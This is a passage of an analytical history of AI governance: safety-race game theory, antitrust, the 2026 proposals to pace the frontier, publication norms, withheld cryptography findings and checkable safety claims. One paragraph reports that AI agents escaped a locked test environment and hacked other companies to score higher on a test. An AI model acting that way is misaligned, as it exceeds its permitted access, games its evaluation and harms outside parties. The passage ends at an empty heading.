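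Somebody would have to judge whether the rival had good values, whether it was careful enough, and how likely it was to succeed. OpenAI named nobody to do this, so presumably it meant to judge for itself. It would have been assessing a competitor whose unpublished work it couldn't see, when it had the most to lose by conceding. The promise to concede also doesn't cover a close race. If OpenAI believed it was as near to AGI as its rival, it could reasonably conclude that the condition had not been met. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough, which committed it to staying near the front of a race it feared.

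OpenAI still cited the promise in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. He wrote, much more vaguely, that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain the omission. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, heise noted that the new principles put far more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI.

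### Why safety pays too little

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, assumed that many AI companies would like to be careful and asked why those companies might cut corners anyway.

Being careful takes money and time. A company has to test its systems, study their likely effects on society, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. It may also have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or turn down business, such as some kinds of facial recognition.

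In most industries, companies accept the cost of making products safe because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were all weaker in AI.

Customers can't tell how safe a neural network is, just as they can't check aviation software for themselves. Waiting to see what goes wrong is risky because some failures may be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, and an overconfident developer will test too little.

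Liability works badly when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, as when a court system buys software that predicts reoffending and defendants suffer from its mistakes. It also works badly when the harm is spread thinly, since it would be hard to hold any one company responsible for a general loss of trust in what people read online. And a company can't pay out more than it has, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, it has little financial reason to worry about how much worse the disaster might be.

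There was hardly any regulation aimed at AI in 2019. Askell and colleagues expected good rules to be hard to write, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology and because companies could move to another country.

Competition makes this worse. If every company wants to finish first and one cuts its safety testing to go faster, the others' chances fall, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as if they had all been careful, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from moving quickly, but Askell and colleagues thought that regulation, liability and market pressure had kept them from a similar race by raising the minimum level of safety they can get away with.

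The argument depends on an advantage to going first, which Askell and colleagues admitted might not exist. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. They cited business research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" rather than a forecast.

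Anthropic's history gives some support to their doubt. It started more than five years after OpenAI, and by September 2026 it was beating OpenAI "at its own game", according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But this plainly hasn't led the leaders to relax, because a latecomer can overtake them. Askell and colleagues had allowed for a race with no finishing line, in which companies speed up merely to stay ahead.

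### When cooperation pays

To find out what would help, Askell and colleagues used a simple game in which two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly (cooperate) or not (defect). A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only it defects and *d* if both defect. Its estimate of the probability that the other company will cooperate is *p*.

On average, cooperating is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and defecting is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, cooperating is the better choice when

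*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In an invented example, a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful (*a*), −2 if only the rival cuts corners (*b*), 3 if only the company does (*c*) and 0 if both do (*d*). Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to be careful. If it puts the chance at 60%, it will cut corners, because it expects 1.8 from doing so and 1.6 from being careful. If the rival reasons the same way, both get 0 instead of the 4 they would get if both were careful.

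Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One of them changes *p* and the other four change the payoffs:

| Factor | What changes | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company thinks its rival is more likely to cooperate (*p* rises) | Still 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Joint caution is worth more (*a* rises from 4 to 5) | 1/2 |
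| Low exposure | Being the only careful company costs less (*b* rises from −2 to −1) | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival pays less (*c* falls from 3 to 2) | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Joint carelessness is worse for both (*d* falls from 0 to −1) | 1/2 |

(One of the paper's footnotes swaps *b* and *c*, but the main text has them the right way round.)

The example is fairly hopeful, because a company does better by cooperating with a careful rival than by exploiting it. If *c* were 5, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a company would do better to defect even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate. If a government then fined any company that defected, and the fine lowered its payoff by 2, *c* would fall to 3 and *d* to −2, and cooperating would be the better choice at any level of trust above zero. In the hopeful version, companies might be able to cooperate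 through meetings, openness and promises, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

Askell and colleagues listed several ways the game is too simple. Companies can be cautious to different degrees, may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. But they added in a footnote that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, reducing that benefit.

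Cooperation is also harder with more than two companies. If a careful company has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all four do is about 66%. If one defector is enough to spoil the arrangement, that chance is just below the threshold in the example.

### What companies could do about it

The paper ends with four strategies:

- **Correct mistaken beliefs**, for instance that companies can safely ignore security risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Askell and colleagues also warned against hostile rhetoric about AI races, which can be self-fulfilling.
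- **Work together on research** that everyone needs, such as ways to verify how a system will behave, shared benchmarks and defences against synthetic media.
- **Open up development to outsiders**, by explaining release decisions, letting visitors into the lab or paying people to find flaws. Audits, which OpenAI's staff took up in 2020, have the same purpose. Companies could open up a little at a time, so that none of them risks much at any one step.
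- **Add rewards and penalties**, from public praise to legal sanctions to early access to the newest computing hardware.

AI companies can do most of the first three by themselves, but they can't fine each other. Askell and colleagues' examples suggest that this is a serious gap. They compared Responsible Care, a scheme run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Most people who have studied both think the nuclear scheme has worked better, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. The Partnership on AI had no such regulator behind it.

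### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so some cooperation between rivals is illegal. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

Askell and colleagues distinguished cooperating on safety from ceasing to compete, and recommended joint research only where it complied with antitrust law. They pointed to work by Cullen O'Keefe on a form of self-regulation that would comply. Brundage, O'Keefe and their co-authors warned in an appendix to their 2020 report on checkable safety claims that even collaboration with a beneficial purpose can raise antitrust problems.

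Developers can probably share research on how to test a model without breaking competition law. An agreement not to train a larger model until next year looks much more like a limit on output, so the agreements most likely to slow a race also carry the most risk of a court challenge. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead would raise the same legal question.

Companies faced this problem directly in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). About a week later, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and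 SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an exemption. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law already leaves room for genuine safety cooperation.

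### Pacing the frontier, 2026

The companies and their employees had already raised the subject that summer. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted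 to be able to slow down if necessary but were not asking for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is a short version of Askell and colleagues' argument. Axios also reported Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. So at least one employer welcomed the pressure, and the letter was not purely a case of staff pressing their employers.

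On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the labs. He also wanted a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Also on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for labs to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new capability threshold.

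These proposals match the 2019 paper quite closely. Evaluators inside a lab would let its rivals know whether it was keeping its word, which would raise trust. A legal waiting period would reduce what a lab gains by defecting. The OpenAI break-ins probably also changed how executives saw the shared downside. Amodei wrote that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

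Amodei also has a more optimistic theory of competition, which he calls the race to the top. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. If he is right, the market for researchers rewards safety in a way that the market for products doesn't. Askell and colleagues had noted that employees care about the effects of their work, but did not build this into their game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but suspected that candidates might name a practice just to fit in. He also objected that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well. Amodei is also asking for a law, which implies that he doesn't think the race to the top is enough.

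### Who gains from a slower race

A company that blames competition for its carelessness conveniently shifts the fault from its own choices to its situation. The 2019 paper is open to suspicion on this point because its authors worked for or advised a developer, and stated their belief that many AI companies would prefer to be more responsible. But their reasoning doesn't depend much on that belief, since they mostly treated companies as interested only in profit, which they considered a worst case.

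The suspicion is stronger in 2026, when much more money is involved. Karpf pointed out that the man asking everyone to slow down ran the company that was winning. In the 2019 model, a coordinated slowdown leaves the companies in about the same order as an all-out race would, which makes it easier for them to agree to and benefits whichever company is ahead.

In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, questioned why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules but the makers of small custom models can't.

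In the game, a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff, *b*, which in principle answers the September complaint. In practice, the strength of that answer depends on how bad *b* is, and Anthropic has tested this a little. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new one for capabilities research. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants to impose on everyone. Anthropic may have chosen so short a wait because it thinks waiting alone would hurt it, or because it would rather propose rules than follow them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer absurdly small. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares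 rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to do much harm.

The charge of regulatory capture is partly right, because audits and evaluators cost a large company less relative to its revenue. How much this matters depends on whether the law covers small developers, and Amodei's outline is for frontier AI. He also asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even when they have complied with the new rules.

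Some competitors may not join a pact. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to, according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026). The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December there was no new law and, in VandeHei and Allen's judgment, no real enforcement.

Congress could compel Meta but not a Chinese lab, and Askell and colleagues left rivalry between countries mostly to future research. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls to preserve the American lead. This would make it less risky for American companies to slow down alone, but it would give China little reason to be careful too.

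## Publication norms for AI research, 2019 to 2021

A lab that holds back a risky result loses out if a rival publishes the same thing. OpenAI decided by itself how to release GPT-2 in 2019. Over the next two years, researchers, nonprofits and some of the labs' policy staff tried to work out publication norms, or shared expectations about what AI researchers disclose and withhold. They disagreed about when publishing a method or a model does more harm than good, and about who should decide.

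The policy teams used "publication" broadly. AI researchers post unreviewed drafts online, write blog posts, and release code, data and trained models, so an editor who rejects a paper may not keep the research from becoming public.

### What other fields do

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", referring to a custom in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. The Partnership on AI saw a difficulty in copying this custom, because Microsoft can repair its own software, but nobody is responsible for fixing the weakness in human eyesight that a realistic fake video exploits. A lab could warn the people who build fake-video detectors, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and asking around for the right people might reveal that the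 technique exists.

Biologists have had longer to think about dangerous results and still argue about them. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered cutting parts of a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. In 2018 another journal published a method for making horsepox, although microbiologists worried that it could help someone bring back smallpox. Biologists do have biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratory work according to its risk, and the Partnership thought AI researchers might adopt something similar.

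### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had relied too readily on computer security, OpenAI for its vocabulary and its critics for their arguments. Richard Socher of Salesforce wrote that language models, like security research, had to be accessible so that people could find defences. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe, both at Oxford, doubted that practices developed for software flaws would suit AI.

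Shevlane and Dafoe first considered how publication helps an attacker. It makes the most difference to people in what they called the "Goldilocks zone", who could use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Who falls into the zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea is most useful to skilled groups that had not quite thought of it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since an expert could write it after reading the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

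Publication also helps defenders, but only if a fix exists and they can spread it at a reasonable cost. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

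Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would be hard to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software patch cannot change. Detection software might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. When the developers of Grover, the fake news generator, kept only the articles that passed a detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

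Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that the defenders are sometimes large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could make the same discoveries on their own. Publication would therefore help such a company less than it would help a fraudster. They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

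Shevlane and Dafoe argued from differences between the fields and did not measure how often publication had helped attackers or defenders. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, so they offered the framework as one input to a decision. Brundage and Clark had commented on the paper, which broadly favoured the kind of caution OpenAI had shown but faulted the analogy OpenAI had used to explain itself.

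Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe told them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is less convincing because it depends on other labs following it too. A lab that withholds a result alone may lose credit for the discovery without preventing any harm.

### From a dinner to a white paper

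In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the company and the Partnership on AI held a dinner to discuss whether review before publication could work. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a program that finds security flaws automatically, along with its code, training data and trained model.

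The guests doubted that one company could keep a result secret for long. Other labs might publish similar work within months or years, and the news might leak sooner. Withholding a result would therefore only delay its spread, and the value of the delay depended on what people could do with the extra time. Many guests also thought it would be easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it.

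Leibowicz and colleagues followed the dinner with a survey of 20 AI researchers, which they called unscientific. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some wanted a review before publication, and others wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. The researchers agreed that any rules restricting publication should apply to the whole field, but nobody was in a position to impose such rules.

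The Partnership on AI and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, held two public consultations in May 2020. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended tools to help researchers decide what to publish, a network of peers, statements on the wider impact of research, longer page limits for papers, the publication of expected results, and an overhaul of peer review. It also considered the concern that strict norms would limit innovation and create a "black market" for AI research.

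The Partnership's own recommendations came out in May 2021. Rosie Campbell, who moved to OpenAI soon afterwards, led the writing. Brundage, Shevlane and DeepMind's Iason Gabriel gave feedback. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) has six recommendations for three audiences:

| Audience | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more about the work in each paper |
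| Individual researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier, starting when a team is choosing its ideas |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who point out negative consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have reviewers judge how well authors have engaged with consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate review of papers that may be too risky to publish in full |

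The extra reporting covers a paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences, and the compute it used. The compute figure would help other researchers reproduce the work, but it would also indicate how much money an attacker would need to build something similar. The Partnership suggested that researchers write about consequences in proportion to how much their paper adds. Someone who makes facial recognition slightly more accurate could cite an existing discussion of surveillance instead of writing another one.

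The Partnership on AI wanted leaders to praise people who raise problems because researchers have good reasons to keep quiet. They may lose funding or clients, or a rival may publish first while a review delays their paper.

The Partnership on AI proposed two kinds of review for conferences because authors would stop describing serious risks if reviewers rejected their papers for it. Ordinary reviewers would judge only whether a paper's discussion of risks was thorough, and a panel from several disciplines would decide what to do about a dangerous paper. The panel could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages, or give the code only to people it had vetted.

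### What the Partnership thought could go wrong

The Partnership on AI listed the drawbacks of its own proposals. The extra work would take time from researchers and already overstretched reviewers. If conferences introduced the rules badly, researchers would see them as a formality and come to resent any discussion of ethics. Authors and reviewers who completed the process might gain a false sense of security, since nobody can foresee every consequence.

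Some of the incentives could also have the opposite effect. Researchers may play down their results if they have to write more about important ones. Companies may discuss minor risks to distract readers from those of their main business. A careful account of how criminals could use a technique may give them ideas, so the Partnership suggested that conferences could let reviewers read some of these discussions without publishing them.

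It also acknowledged that reviewers might unfairly reject harmless work, that people would judge the same risk differently, and that redaction and staged release arguably conflict with scientific openness. It said researchers should use these measures only in rare cases.

The larger weakness is that the recommendations hardly touch company decisions about releasing models, which had started the debate. A conference can turn down a paper, but it can't stop a company from putting a model on its website. The Partnership asked companies to review their research earlier and, ideally, to explain how they reviewed it, while noting that they rarely made the details public. It also raised the idea of requiring authors to disclose who funded a paper and what edits their company had made, which would have mattered for independence. It wasn't sure how to enforce this and left it out of the six recommendations.

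Outside decision-makers might have helped. The Partnership on AI encouraged the field to consider a body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. But the board's record gave little reason for optimism. It once recommended that researchers remove parts of a paper, then changed its mind after they submitted a revised version, so it is unclear whether they would have complied. An American board would also have no authority over labs in other countries.

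### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had already tried one of these ideas for its 2020 meeting, when it required every submission to include a "broader impact" statement on the work's effects on society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and the organisers gave little guidance on how to write it.

Authors interpreted "broader impacts" differently. Some followed the US National Science Foundation, which uses the phrase for the benefits that applicants promise in return for a grant, and explained how their work would help society. Others thought the organisers wanted only the harms. *AI Ethics Statements*, a study of the statements from all of that year's papers, found that authors tended to discuss positive effects more than negative ones. They often wrote about privacy, fairness, robustness and safety (*AI Ethics Statements*, 2021).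 The imbalance could reflect self-interest as well as confusion over the instructions, since authors have a reason to speak well of their own papers.

According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, found that they treated the requirement with "nonchalance" and saw it as a "burden". Most had spent less than two hours on the statement. The sample was small, but two hours is a light burden and very little time for a task that few of them were trained for.

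In March 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist. It covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics as well as effects on society, and removed the ambiguity by asking specifically about "negative societal impacts". The Partnership welcomed the extra structure. But a checklist is easier to complete without thinking, and the organisers had changed the format after only one year. *AI Ethics Statements*, published that November, cautioned that one round, with few examples for authors to follow, was not enough to judge the idea of a statement.

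### The case for openness

According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI had done harm by withholding GPT-2. They thought this weakened the academic norm of openness and made the company's results harder to replicate and verify. People working on AI policy, who lose less from secrecy because they don't need to repeat the experiments, mostly approved.

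Supporters of open publication have better arguments than custom. Scientists find their mistakes when other people check their work, and students learn by reproducing it. Publication lets outsiders benefit from a discovery and independent researchers look for dangers that the developers missed. It also shows the public what a lab is working on, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged, and without that knowledge it is hard to hold the lab to account. Nearly all research has these benefits, while only some of it is dangerous. Even a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may be worth publishing for its other uses.

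Secrecy is also easy to abuse. The Partnership on AI described a company that restricts publication in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. An outsider would have trouble telling this company from a sincerely cautious one, because both withhold the evidence. The Partnership thought researchers should usually publish as openly as possible, and otherwise look for something between full release and no release. For example, they could announce a publication date in advance or wait until another group was close to publishing the same thing.

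This argument is stronger for publishing a paper than for publishing everything that goes with it. Readers can check much of a result without the trained model, and the model is what a person with little skill would find most useful. Supporters of openness can reply that other researchers often need the model to check how it behaves, as the groups that wanted to study GPT-2 did.

### Withholding in 2025 and 2026

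The labs never adopted a common rule. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, largely for competitive reasons. If so, the restrictions were closer to the commercial secrecy that the Partnership had warned about, and had little to do with the 2019 worries about misuse.

Anthropic treated different findings from its 2026 cryptography research differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

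In November Anthropic had new results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It gave them to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's independent *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the day Anthropic published, and explained that the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier ones against the current US standards.

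Anthropic and OpenAI were far more secretive about another discovery. While testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

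Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this decision. Newer encryption standards avoid the weaknesses by relying on different mathematics, but organisations need a long time to install them. The two companies themselves had planned to switch several years from now. If they published the method today, attackers could use it long before most defenders had switched. But two labs had found the weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same. Withholding the method gives defenders more time, as the dinner guests had said in 2019, but nobody can tell how much.

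It also left the public unable to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades because of what AI companies had told it privately. The same day, it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

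Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, had written the day before that responsible disclosure was essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also warned against slowing the research. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and attempted attacks, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument to justify testing what their models can do. That is a fair use of it, but the open scrutiny she praised can't happen while the methods are secret.

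Two companies and one government decided what the rest of the world would learn about widely used cryptography. This resembles the sharing within trusted groups that some researchers had favoured in the 2019 survey, except that the companies and the government chose whom to trust. Outsiders can at least see that both companies have brought forward their own systems' switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, an expense they would have little reason to take on if they thought the weaknesses were trivial.

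## Making developers' safety claims checkable, 2020

In 2020 the public had to take AI companies' word for most of what they claimed about their own caution. More than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles for AI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that these principles were not binding and that outsiders were badly placed to judge whether a company was following them. They pointed out that people trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that make flying safe, not because manufacturers advertise a concern for safety. Rival developers couldn't easily check each other's claims either, and a company is more likely to cut corners if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing so.

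The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Thirty-five people attended, including Clark, Askell, Hadfield and DeepMind's William Isaac. Specialists then drafted the parts on their own subjects, and the report listed 59 authors from 30 institutions. Ten authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation and five worked for Google. Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI led the writing with Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and Jasmine Wang of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Only these five took responsibility for the whole report. The others contributed ideas or text and did not necessarily agree with the rest of it.

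### From a promise to a checkable claim

Brundage and colleagues called a claim verifiable if it was falsifiable and people could use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it was to be true. They did not require mathematical proof, which was out of reach for most properties of AI systems.

One typical promise cited in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" is that a company will assess and report any harmful effects its systems have on society. If the company then reports nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it found no harm, didn't look, or looked and kept quiet. The company could instead make a narrower promise, such as letting at least three research groups that it does not pay use the full version of any language model for eight weeks before release, and publishing their findings unedited within a month.

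Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence already take claims apart with a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is an assertion, evidence is whatever could support it, and an argument explains why the evidence does support it. The invented promise contains three smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Three groups that the company doesn't pay took part | Signed agreements, payment records and the groups' own statements |
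| They had the full version for eight weeks | Server logs of which version each group used, and when |
| The company published their findings unedited within a month | The groups' own copies, to compare with the published text |

The argument is that groups with enough time and no money at stake will probably find and describe any serious harm. This is the weakest part, because eight weeks may be too short and some harms appear only after millions of people start using a model. A company could fully keep the promise and still release a harmful system. Brundage and colleagues conceded that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones such as safety, but that people care more about the broad ones.

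The report proposed ten mechanisms for producing evidence, with a recommendation for each. Four concern institutions, three concern software and three concern hardware.

### Red teams, bounties and incident reports

Developers often fail to foresee how an attacker could exploit their systems. Brundage and colleagues recommended that every organisation developing AI run red team exercises and share its methods and tools. They also liked the idea of a professional community of red teamers working across companies, which would let small developers share the cost, but they didn't know how it would handle trade secrets.

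Red teaming has since become routine at the big labs. Anthropic published a large red-teaming study in 2022. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside evaluators examined areas including deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments.

People outside a company had little reason to look for bias or safety problems in its systems, and no formal way to report them. Software companies had addressed a similar problem by paying "bug bounties" to people who reported security flaws, and Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers try the same for bias and safety. Twitter held a bias bounty in 2021 for the software that cropped users' pictures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid people to find ways around their models' safeguards, which is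 closer to the safety part of the proposal than the bias part.

The third gap was that companies had little incentive to disclose their own failures, because doing so would embarrass them and mostly benefit others. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share more incidents, possibly through a neutral organisation that would remove the companies' names. The Partnership on AI had already begun a public database, but volunteers and contractors compiled it from published reports, so it couldn't include incidents that companies kept private. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

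### Evidence from software

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct plane crashes, but AI developers had no agreed equivalent. Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work out what logs a safety-critical AI system must keep, from the definition of its purpose through its operation, and publish the standards free of charge. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, though this requirement does not yet apply.

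Public records of how developers build general-purpose models remain patchy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no credit on its five largest sources of public training data because the company had not disclosed them. It did give OpenAI credit for explaining how website owners can block its web crawler.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Without it, auditors can observe what a model does in a test but have trouble saying why, or what it would do elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommended funding interpretability research aimed at risk assessment and auditing, and warned that a clear but wrong explanation could make people trust a system they shouldn't. By November 2026, OpenAI had contracted Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its outside assessors.

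The last software mechanism was privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of techniques that let a developer train a model without exposing the people in its data. In federated learning, each person's phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise, which the report illustrated with a survey in which each respondent flips a coin, answers honestly on heads, and on tails flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. Nobody can tell whether any one person's "yes" was honest, but the true share can still be estimated. If 40% say yes, 25 of those percentage points come from chance and 15 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 30%.

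Privacy-preserving machine learning methods were hard to use, and researchers had no common way to compare them, so Brundage and colleagues recommended shared tools and standard measures of performance. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy. It was less capable than ordinary models of the time, as models trained this way usually are.

### Evidence from hardware

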